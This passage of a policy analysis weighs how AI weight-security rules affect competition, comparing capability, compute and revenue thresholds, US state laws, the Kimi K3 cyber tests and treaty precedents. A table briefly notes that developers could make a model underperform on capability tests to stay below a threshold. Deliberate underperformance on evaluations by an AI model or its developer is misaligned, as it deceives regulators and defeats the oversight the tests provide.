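The third premise is already partly true of the draft SL5 standard, and a usable standard would be hard to write without the companies' engineers. But their help with drafting doesn't necessarily make the rules stricter.

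In the cases that Mitch and colleagues studied, industry influence tended to make standards less strict. Auditors found that the cybersecurity standards written by the North American electricity industry didn't fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards body. Mitch and colleagues think an industry-run certification scheme for AI would probably also adopt more lenient requirements than a government one, to avoid discouraging companies from joining. Such lenient rules are bad for security, but they don't keep new developers out of the market.

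The electricity industry also sought binding rules for itself. Its standards body, NERC, ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow it. NERC then lobbied for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005. Utilities share a grid, and a careless one can cause blackouts for the rest, so they had a good reason to want enforcement apart from any advantage it gave large utilities over small ones.

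Supporting a rule because it burdens competitors is a strategy economists call "raising rivals' costs", and it is profitable only under certain conditions. Of the two hypothetical developers in the discussion of costs, the incumbent would spend $1.2 billion a year to comply with an SL5 rule. If the rule drove out the small developer and the incumbent took over all $800 million of its revenue, half of it profit, the incumbent would gain $400 million a year, a third of what it spends on compliance. To break even, the incumbent would need the rule to remove three such rivals, or one that would otherwise have grown much larger.

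A rule that requires SL3 costs almost nothing extra to a company that has already reached SL3, so the company profits even if the rule reduces competition only slightly. An incumbent that wanted to keep others out would therefore favour rules at about its current security level and resist stricter ones. The leading developers' published policies, which plan for SL3 or SL4 at most, fit this prediction, but they fit equally well with the explanation that these companies dislike spending money on security.

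Some measures both improve security and protect established developers. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes one. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed risky queries to a weaker model. One category was distillation, in which somebody trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one from its outputs. Anthropic told users about the switch in every category except this one. Researchers accused it of hampering open-source work and centralising power, and within two days it apologised and made the switch visible. RAND recommends limits on imitation as a security measure at SL3, but they also hold back competitors who want to learn from the leading model. An outsider can't tell from the measure itself which purpose mattered more to the company.

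Showing that incumbents seek weight security rules to exclude rivals would take lobbying records or internal documents. The Stimson Center offers neither, and it thinks malice probably did not motivate Anthropic's decisions. Its main complaint also concerns limits on who may use a model, which a weight security rule doesn't require. A company can guard its weights closely and still sell access to almost anyone. The claim about motive is plausible but unproven, and it matters least of the three claims in deciding whether a rule is good.

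### Whether training costs exclude entrants first

A security rule doesn't exclude a company that couldn't afford to train a leading model anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If the nearly $200 million that Google reportedly spent on Gemini Ultra in 2023 grew at those rates, a leading model would cost between $1.6 billion and $8.6 billion in 2026. The hypothetical fixed security cost of $400 million a year is between 5% and 25% of that. This comparison slightly understates the cost of security, because it recurs every year while each training run is paid for once.

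Most states lack the chips as well. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. A rule about how to guard a frontier training run changes very little for the remaining countries.

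Below the frontier, security can come to cost more than training, because a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach as methods improve. DeepSeek claimed in January 2025 to rival the leading reasoning models at a fraction of their cost. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train this year and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. Next year it would cost $333 million, less than the $400 million security bill. The year after, it would cost $111 million, and security would cost more than three times as much as training.

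A security rule's effect on entry depends heavily on whether its threshold rises with the frontier. If it does, the capital needed to build a model above the threshold will exclude nearly everyone before security requirements do. If the threshold stays at a fixed capability because that capability remains dangerous, security gradually becomes the main barrier for companies that could otherwise afford to build such a model. The entrenchment argument is strong only in this second case.

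### Publishing weights as a way in

Newer developers can avoid the cost of guarding weights by publishing them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and adapt. Its developer doesn't have to keep the finished weights secret or run the model for every customer. Open weights also help companies and states that don't train models themselves. Gomes argues that in countries without large computing clusters, downloading a smaller open model and adapting it locally is one of the few realistic ways to gain some AI capability of their own.

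A strict obligation to secure weights would close this route. Nobody can protect a file from theft while offering it to the public, so without an exemption the obligation amounts to a ban on open release above the threshold. A developer that had planned to publish its weights would have to pay the full cost of security or keep its model below the threshold. Users of open models would keep the copies they already have but lose access to future models above the threshold.

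Whether a treaty would forbid the release of an open model can depend on where it sets the capability threshold. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint test of its hacking ability by British and American government institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, which the most capable closed models did for about 20 flaws. A treaty covering any model able to complete the network attack would have forbidden Kimi K3's release, while one covering only models able to take full control in the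 second test would have allowed it.

Gomes also argues that restricting open models moves risk around instead of reducing it, because people who lose access will turn to smuggled hardware, unsupervised services or foreign providers, where nobody can monitor them. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This is good evidence that buyers evade controls on chips, but only indirect evidence about weights, because smugglers can buy chips on an open market but would have to steal a model that its developer never released.

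He also points out that removing a model's safety training can take as few as ten examples and cost less than 20 cents, and that this has worked on closed models whose developers let customers adjust them. But the developer of a closed model can watch for such adjustments and cut the customer off, which isn't possible once weights are published. Gomes says the equalising effect of openness can't be separated from its risks. He proposes moving the controls into the chips, which would check what they run. Developers could then keep publishing weights, but replacing the chips already in use would take years.

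Established developers, as well as outsiders, release model weights openly. Meta pioneered the practice among the large American companies, and Alibaba is now among the leaders. Running free weights still requires hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory, many times what a single AI chip can hold, so a state without a data centre gains little from being allowed to download it.

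The security case for limiting open release is strong. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. If that estimate is right, state-proof protection of a closed model keeps its capabilities from a hostile state for less than a year, after which the state can download a similar open model. Negotiators who want such expensive protection to last longer will have to limit open release too. The entrenchment argument is most persuasive here, because the restriction that makes weight security worth paying for is also the one that newer developers and less-resourced states would feel most.

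### When the lost competition is worth it

The obvious reply is that an insecure entrant puts everyone at risk. Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind several of the regimes they reviewed. In the electricity and payment card industries, one careless company could undermine the whole system. At chemical plants and nuclear reactors, an accident or theft would hurt the public far more than the company, so the company had too little reason to prevent it. On this view, a newer developer that saves money on security is shifting part of its costs onto others, not just operating more efficiently than its rivals. The same is true of any incumbent whose security falls short of what its models need.

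The reply justifies requiring security, but it doesn't show that an entrant that can't pay should leave. The earlier example of six holders, with the sixth much less secure than the rest, illustrates the difference. Assume, again only for illustration, that a theft does $10 billion of harm and that securing the sixth holder to the others' level costs $400 million a year.

| The sixth holder | Yearly chance of a theft | Expected harm | Added security cost | Total |
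|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays insecure | 36.7% | $3.67 billion | none | $3.67 billion |
| Stays and becomes secure | 11.4% | $1.14 billion | $0.40 billion | $1.54 billion |
| Gives up its weights | 9.6% | $0.96 billion | none | $0.96 billion |

Leaving the sixth holder insecure is clearly worse than securing it. The last two totals differ by $580 million, so the world is better off securing the company than having it leave if it adds more than that each year through lower prices, better products or services that nobody else offers.

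A company collects only part of the value it creates. Suppose one is worth $1 billion a year to the world but earns only $300 million before security costs. It can't pay $400 million for security, so a uniform obligation drives it out of the market, and the world loses $420 million a year on balance. In this case the rule reduces competition more than safety requires, even if nobody intended that and every security measure in the rule is necessary. Paying the company's security costs for it would avoid the loss.

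The answer depends heavily on how much harm a theft would do. If a theft did $100 billion of harm, the company would have to be worth about $2.2 billion a year to justify the small risk that remains after it is secured, and a rule that pushed it out would be justified. People who expect stolen weights to cause a catastrophe can therefore accept every premise of the entrenchment argument and still favour a strict rule. Those who expect the owner mainly to lose its commercial lead should worry much more about competition. This disagreement about harm probably matters more than the disputes about cost or motive.

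### What eased the burden in other industries

Mitch and colleagues treat two principles as the basis of workable regimes: proportionality, meaning that requirements fit a company's risk and capacity, and consultation with the companies affected. Several regimes set requirements by risk. Others, such as the payment card industry's, let a company substitute its own measures if these achieve the same result. Government auditors helped chemical plants write security plans that suited each site. The Pentagon offers small contractors free counselling and training, particularly where it can't relax the requirements.

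Flexible rules, which say only what a company must achieve, can backfire because working out how to comply takes expertise that small companies lack. Small medical practices struggled with the risk assessments that US health privacy rules require, and the health department had to supply templates and software. Detailed rules can be easier to follow, as one security manager told Mitch and colleagues about the requirements for classified work. A newer AI developer might well prefer a long list of exact instructions to a short clause that only requires "SL5".

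Letting companies certify their own security is cheap but works badly. Defence contractors did this until a 2019 audit of a sample found missing multifactor authentication and poorly protected sensitive files. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to pay for an outside assessment. Outside assessment causes delays when there are too few assessors. The US programme that approves cloud services for federal use fell behind on applications, and some agencies used unapproved services in the meantime. A year's wait for approval could harm a newer developer as much as the cost of the security itself.

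Mitch and colleagues couldn't tell which regimes produced the best security, because little data on security is public. So it isn't known how much protection these concessions gave up. Most of them also mainly help companies that lack knowledge or staff. Free training does little for a developer that knows it needs a shielded building but can't afford one.

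## Tiers set by model capability and tiers set by developer size

A tiered obligation is stricter or looser depending on a stated property of the model or its developer. It can exempt a developer from building a shielded room, which free training and templates can't do. A capability tier depends on how much harm a thief could do with the weights, and a size tier depends on how much the developer can afford. For most companies the two give the same result, because the most capable models have mostly come from rich developers. The results differ for a small developer with a dangerous model, which must pay for full protection under a capability tier but can leave the weights poorly guarded under a size tier.

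### What a threshold can measure

| Variable | What it measures | How a developer could stay below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tested capability | What the model can do on set tasks, such as an attack on a simulated network | Make the model underperform, or test it half-heartedly |
| Training compute | The number of calculations in training, a proxy for capability | Use more efficient methods, imitate a larger model, or adapt someone else's |
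| Revenue | Ability to pay | Delay sales, give the model away, or live on investors' money |
| Research spending | Resources going into new models | Book costs under another heading, or let a partner supply the chips |
| Number of users | Reach, and exposure to misuse by customers | Keep the model for internal use, or sell through other companies |

Tested capability is the closest of these measures to what matters, but Belfield points out that governments often learn what a system can do only after training or even after release, when someone may already have stolen it. Training compute is the usual substitute, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Belfield also expects compute to track wealth, since an organisation that can pay for a huge training run can usually pay for compliance too. A compute threshold therefore serves as both a capability tier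 and a size tier, but only while capable models remain expensive to train.

Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, but a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and not yet launched a product has no revenue. A test based on research spending would cover it, unless a cloud company supplied the computing power in exchange for shares and the two disagreed about what the computing power was worth.

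The number of users is the least useful variable for setting weight-security tiers, because a model that only its developer uses may still be the best target for a thief. The EU's AI Act includes the number of registered business users among its criteria for identifying models with "systemic risk". That criterion makes sense for harms that spread through customers, but it has little to do with theft.

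### What current laws require

| Rule | Who must protect weights | Main duty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | In force from 1 January 2027 |
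| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | In force from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Duties since August 2025; the Code is voluntary |

California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". The law doesn't specify a security level or the attackers that developers must defend against. A company that described SL2 measures and carried them out would comply, even if it expected foreign intelligence services to attack. This duty is far too light to drive anyone out of the market,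 but it also doesn't provide security that can withstand state attackers.

If a developer meets this law's compute threshold but not its revenue threshold, the law does not require it to protect its weights. It must still publish a short report with each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer of any size would not otherwise have to report under this law that a foreign state had copied its best model.

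The law also leaves out companies that hold frontier weights they didn't train. A data centre that runs another company's model isn't a frontier developer, nor is a company that adapts someone else's model using little computing power of its own. Yet the case for a uniform duty was strongest for companies that host a frontier model carelessly.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. The legislature says in the enacted text that it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but concedes that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

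New York's original RAISE Act used a different test. It covered models that passed the compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025, negotiated amendments, and signed those on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's two tests. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic AI research. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to spend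 hundreds of millions on SL5.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. A company that first qualifies as large after the start date gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. That may be enough time to find an auditor, but it is too little to prepare for SL5.

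Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models people in these states can use, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

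The EU has no revenue test for weight security. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply. Signatories set a security goal specifying which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Smaller companies can use simplified procedures and ask the EU's AI Office for support with some measures, but their size doesn't excuse them from protecting weights. The Code does exempt a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

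### Four cases

These laws require little, so a misplaced threshold does limited damage. The same mistake would matter much more if the threshold triggered an SL5 duty. Suppose a large developer has revenue of $40 billion and a small one has $300 million, and each has either a dangerous model or a harmless one. A model is "harmless" here if a thief could do little damage to the public with it, even if the owner lost money.

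| Case | Needs state-proof security? | Capability tier | Revenue tier | Compute and revenue tests together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, dangerous model | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless training was unusually efficient |
| Large developer, harmless model | No | Exempt | Covered (wrong) | Usually exempt |
| Small developer, dangerous model | Yes | Covered | Exempt (wrong) | Exempt (wrong) |
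| Small developer, harmless model | No | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

A capability tier classifies all four cases correctly if the tests are accurate, but it is still harsh in the third. Under the earlier cost assumptions of $400 million a year plus 2% of revenue, the small developer would owe $406 million a year, which is more than its revenue.

A revenue tier wrongly exempts the small developer and wrongly covers the large developer's harmless model, and the first mistake is more serious. Assume again that a theft does $10 billion of harm and that proper security cuts the yearly risk of theft from 30% to 2%. Exempting the small developer saves about $0.4 billion but adds $2.8 billion of expected harm, a net loss of $2.4 billion a year. Covering the large developer's harmless model wastes $1.2 billion. Adding a compute test, as the American states do, removes most of that waste but still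 exempts the small developer.

If a theft did less than about $1.4 billion of damage, protecting the small developer's weights to SL5 would cost more than it saved (0.28 × $1.4 billion ≈ $0.4 billion). Under the state laws, a risk is catastrophic if it could cause at least $1 billion of property damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A treaty that used this definition to decide which models need SL5 would include some that aren't worth the expense on property damage alone, though counting deaths and injuries could easily change that. The treaty could require SL3 for such models and keep SL5 for those that could do much greater harm.

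The $500 million threshold would also be a poor guide to which developers can afford SL5. The developer in the earlier examples with $800 million in revenue counts as large in all three states, but SL5 would cost about half that revenue.

### Kimi K3 as a test of both approaches

How dangerous a model is varies by degree. Kimi K3, an open model, completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is much newer than the American leaders. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 also compared it with GLM-5.2, previously the leading open model for hacking, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. On the separate test with known software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

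The simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, its designers had deliberately left a path open, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

The institutes switched off the safeguards of the closed American models for these tests. Woodward and Rogoyski note this as a caveat, because customers never get those models without safeguards. For weight security it is the right comparison, since a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

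A capability tier would need a more reliable measure than whether the model completes the attack. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, ten new attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a rule covering "any model that completes the attack" would miss it. A developer allowed to run the whole series three times and submit the most favourable result would have a 72% chance of getting at least one series with no successes. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure. The testers also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, but a thief might use more.

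It is unclear whether the American state laws cover Kimi K3, because UK AISI and CAISI published neither Moonshot's revenue nor the model's training compute. The compute can't be worked out from the model's size alone, because training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and some designs use only a small part of the model at a time. If Kimi K3 used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, training would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 6 trillion tokens. If it used only 100 billion, training would need about 167 trillion tokens to get there. Two models with files of the same size can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

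Even if Moonshot passed both tests, the weight clause would not have stopped it from releasing Kimi K3's weights. The clause covers only unreleased weights, and Moonshot later released the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Timing is a problem for capability tiers. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint assessment appeared on 23 July and relied on a small set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. AISI, the British institute, planned to run its broader set of hacking tests once the weights were public, which would be too late to help a regulator decide whether the weights needed protection. A treaty would have to provide access to models before release, including those from developers in other countries.

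Preparing the buildings would be harder still, because some SL5 measures take years of preparation and a developer can cross a capability threshold with a single release. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI, the American institute, found it was only a modest improvement on an earlier Chinese model. About eight months after that release, Moonshot had a model that could complete the simulated attack.

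### Graded protection in nuclear security

Nuclear security has long used tiers that depend on the material. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, sorts material into categories by type and quantity. Its main thresholds are:

| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more |
| II | More than 500 g but less than 2 kg | More than 1 kg but less than 5 kg |
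| III | More than 15 g, up to 500 g | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |

The convention originally set protection levels for international transport and the storage involved in it. Category III material must be stored in an area with controlled access. Category II adds constant surveillance, a physical barrier and a limited number of entrances. Category I adds trustworthiness checks for everyone who enters, and guards in close contact with response forces.

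A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended the convention to civilian material that stays inside a country. It also made the graded approach a general principle, under which protection should reflect the threat, how attractive the material is to a thief, and the possible consequences of theft. The owner's wealth isn't a factor, so a poor state with 5 kilograms of this uranium falls into the same category as a rich one.

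The American rules for chemical plants followed similar logic. Mitch and colleagues explain that the rules applied only to sites with certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. These sites had to meet 18 performance standards but could choose their own methods. In their example, a university that stores high-risk chemicals in a building on an open campus would do better to control access to the building than to fence the campus. New York instead exempts universities, although a stolen model can do the same damage whether a university or a company trained it.

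The nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but a capability test has to estimate what a determined user might do with a model. A thief can also combine several small thefts of plutonium, which is one reason to start the top category at 2 kilograms, a quarter of the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. Several weak models can't be combined into a strong one in the same way, but a thief can train a stolen model further, so an AI threshold also needs some safety margin.

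A bigger difference is that nuclear material has stayed hard to produce. No one finds a cheaper method every year that multiplies the number of parties that own Category I material.

### How falling costs change who is covered

Suppose a certain dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today. If C₀ is the cost now and it falls by a factor f each year, the cost after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / fᵗ.

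| Yearly fall | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| Sixfold | $100 million | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |

Both rates are assumptions. A university department with $10 million could afford to train the model after a little over two years at the slower rate, or after about 15 months at the faster one. A fixed capability tier would then cover the department. If the fixed cost of SL5 stayed at $400 million a year, then after two years security would cost 36 times as much as training at the slower rate and 144 times as much at the faster one.

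A threshold based on training cost has the opposite problem, because it exempts equally capable models once they become cheaper to train. The original RAISE Act would have covered a model that cost slightly over $100 million to train. Two years later, at the slower rate, an equally capable model would cost $11 million and be exempt.

Compute thresholds have the same weakness to the extent that costs fall because of better methods rather than cheaper chips. If better methods accounted for the whole threefold fall, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. DeepSeek-V3 is already an example of the problem, since its training used about a thirtieth of the American threshold. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

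Over time, a fixed capability tier covers developers that are less and less able to pay for security, while a fixed compute or cost tier exempts increasingly dangerous models.

### Whether the threshold should move

Belfield says the compute threshold should rise so that it affects only a few systems at the frontier. He thinks training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is 2,000 times the present American threshold. California's law similarly requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, from January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions so that they apply to models "at the frontier" and to "well-resourced" developers.

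Regulating only the most capable models at any given time keeps the number of regulated companies small, which helps newer developers. But this is hard to justify for weight security, because a model doesn't become harmless when someone builds a better one. If a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen in 2026, a stolen copy can probably still do so in 2029.

Better defences are a more convincing reason to raise a threshold. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. As organisations fix these, a given level of hacking skill should do less damage. Defences against new pathogens probably improve more slowly, so a treaty could raise its threshold for hacking without raising the one for biology.

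Another good reason to relax security requirements is that a stronger model is already public. The EU's Code exempts developers from guarding a closed model that is weaker than one anyone can download. Now that Kimi K3 has been released, the exemption could apply to any closed model clearly weaker than it. Newer developers would benefit most, since they are more often behind the best open models, and little security would be lost because a thief could download the better model instead.

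The exemption should require the closed model to be weaker than the open one in every dangerous area, because a model can be weaker at hacking but stronger at biology. The exemption also means that one developer's decision to publish a model can greatly change everyone else's duties, which is another reason for a treaty to deal with open release directly.

A yearly review may be too slow, whatever the rule for moving the threshold. Moonshot went from Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3 in less than a year.

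### The case for regulating the company

Some of these problems disappear if the duty applies to the company as a whole. Most SL5 measures, such as vetted staff, guarded buildings, an isolated network and a record of suppliers, belong to an organisation, and a developer can't acquire them for one model and drop them for the next. The company can also start preparing before it knows exactly what its next model will be able to do, and regulators don't have to argue over the status of every new version.

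A company-wide duty also covers models that never reach customers. The state laws already cover these models in part by requiring large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A revenue threshold is also predictable. California's review of definitions must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Last year's revenue does well on both criteria. All three states also count affiliates' revenue, which stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by placing its models in a small subsidiary.

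A company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, as the four cases showed. A sharp revenue threshold also gives developers just below it a reason to turn away customers when compliance is expensive. If an SL5 duty began at $500 million in revenue, a developer with $499 million would pay nothing, but another $2 million in sales would require it to spend about $410 million on compliance.

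A treaty could use company size and training compute as early warnings, and model capability to set the final level of protection. Mitch and colleagues sketch a government-run scheme that would suit this approach. Developers would first register a model and assess it themselves. The regulator would then assign it to a tier by risk, review the developer's security plan and inspect the site. If registration came well before training, a newer developer would at least have some notice of a large security bill.

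### Capability tiers with help scaled to size

The state laws use revenue to decide who has to protect weights at all. Revenue could instead decide who pays. Every holder of covered weights would meet the same standard, but a developer would contribute only up to a fixed share of its revenue, and a fund would pay the rest. If K is the cost of compliance, R is revenue and s is the maximum share, then

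the developer pays the smaller of K and sR.

With s at 3%, the developer with $40 billion in revenue pays its full $1.2 billion bill. The one with $300 million pays $9 million of its $406 million bill, and the fund pays the other $397 million. A developer needs no help once 3% of its revenue covers its whole bill. Its payment doesn't jump at any level of revenue, so no developer gains by turning customers away.

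The fund would need about $4 billion a year to support ten such developers, more than three times what the large developer spends on its own security. New York already charges large developers proportionate shares of the cost of administering its law, which is a modest precedent for making incumbents contribute. But paying a regulator's expenses is very different from paying to secure a competitor, and incumbents would presumably resist the latter.

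Help also shouldn't be automatic. In the earlier example of six holders, securing the sixth was better than having it give up the weights only if the company added more than $580 million a year in value. A fund that supported every applicant would sometimes pay $400 million to preserve a company that provides little public benefit.

Falling costs make this problem worse, because each additional holder adds risk even when it is well protected. If five holders each face a 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10%. If cheaper training raised the number of holders to 50, with equally dangerous models and equally good security, the chance would be about 64%.

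## Common but differentiated responsibilities

Common but differentiated responsibilities is the principle that all states share a goal but owe different duties, according to how much each contributed to the problem and how much each can do about it. Environmental treaties have for decades separated states' duties from the question of who pays for them. The same could be done for AI developers by tying the required level of security to a model's capability and the developer's share of the cost to its revenue. A small company could then meet the same standard as a large one without paying the full cost. Negotiators who want less-resourced states to join a weight security treaty could use the principle, but it suits some problems much better than others.

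### What the climate and ozone treaties provide

The best-known statement of the principle is Article 3 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC). It commits states to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and says developed countries should therefore take the lead. It also calls for full consideration of states that would bear "a disproportionate or abnormal burden". The article doesn't specify how much less a poorer state owes, or for how long.

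The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised states only. The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls on developed countries to take the lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on how countries of the Global South could influence AI governance, gives India much of the credit for getting the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities into the Paris text.

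The *Montreal Protocol* (1987), which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is much more exact. Under the original wording of *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years. It had to stay below that limit during the delay, so a country of 50 million people could use up to 15,000 tonnes a year. UNEP's amended text keeps the ten-year delay and its stated purpose of letting these countries meet their "basic domestic needs".

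Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to phase out CFCs, the main group of chemicals it controls, by 1996, and the developing countries covered by Article 5 had to do the same by 2010. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay the extra costs that these developing countries incur in complying. As amended, Article 5 states that their capacity to comply will depend on that money and on the transfer of technology. A country that doesn't receive enough help can notify the other parties, who then decide what to do, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime.

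The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Developing countries therefore had a reason to join besides the money, so it is hard to tell how much of the treaty's wide membership is due to its generous terms.

### Contribution and capacity

Two ideas of fairness support the principle. The first is that whoever caused a problem should do more to fix it. The climate convention's preamble, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past emissions. The second is that whoever can do more should do more, whatever the cause. The preamble also ties each country's response to its capabilities and its "social and economic conditions". Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol combines the two ideas by allowing the delay only for developing countries that used little of the chemicals.

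For emissions the two ideas mostly point to the same states, since countries that industrialised early also became rich. They come apart for AI. Many rich states have no frontier developer, so they have the capacity to pay but contributed little to the danger. Suppose three contributors share a $4 billion annual fund for weight security:

| Contributor | Share of frontier computing power | Share of the three states' income | Pays by contribution | Pays by capacity |
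|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 70% | 40% | $2.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| State B | 20% | 25% | $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| State C | 10% | 35% | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

State C, which is rich but has little frontier AI, would pay more than three times as much under one idea as under the other. A treaty that only repeated the climate convention's phrase would postpone this argument.

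What counts as contributing to the problem is also less obvious. States that train frontier models create the files worth stealing. But SL5 is enormously expensive because of the attackers it is meant to stop, and only a few states have intelligence services capable of such operations. A small state could fairly say that these states should pay because their spies are the reason it needs a shielded building. The complaint has moral force, but it would be hard to turn into a payment rule because governments rarely admit to such operations, whereas computing power is easier to measure.

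### Level, deadline and payer

"Differentiated" can mean that states owe different levels of effort, that they owe the same level by different dates, or that some states pay for others. Each treaty has combined these separate choices differently.

| Agreement | Final level | Deadline | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Binding limits for industrialised states only | The same for states with limits | Mostly each state, with some aid |
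| Montreal Protocol | The same phase-out for all | Ten years later for qualifying developing countries | Richer parties pay the extra costs of poorer ones |
| International Health Regulations | The same core capacities for all | The same, with extensions | Mostly each state |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | The same wording for all | The same | Each state, with voluntary help |

People who call for differentiated responsibilities in AI often don't say whether they mean requiring less protection from smaller states and developers or giving them a larger subsidy. This vagueness does little harm for most AI rules, but for weight security the two options have almost opposite effects on the chance of a theft.

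### The argument for weight security

Applied to model weights, the argument has four premises:

1. Every state would suffer if a thief obtained weights able to cause great harm, so every state has an interest in preventing it.
2. A few states create most of the danger, because they train most of the models worth stealing.
3. States differ enormously in their capacity to protect weights.
4. It is unfair to impose the same burden regardless of contribution and capacity, and states that find a treaty unfair will stay out or fail to comply.

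The conclusion is that the burdens of weight security should differ between states.

States have a common interest in securing weights that could help someone make a pathogen or attack power grids. It's much less clear that they share an interest in securing a model whose theft would mainly reduce its owner's commercial lead. A poor state might even gain from that kind of theft if it made a good model cheap, so a treaty that appealed to a common interest would have to cover only the dangerous weights.

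The second premise is well supported, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. However, this contribution differs from past emissions because carbon dioxide released in 1950 is still warming the planet, whereas a closed model that its developer deleted last year can no longer be stolen. The risk depends on who holds dangerous weights now, and a less-resourced state that chooses to hold them contributes to it from that day on.

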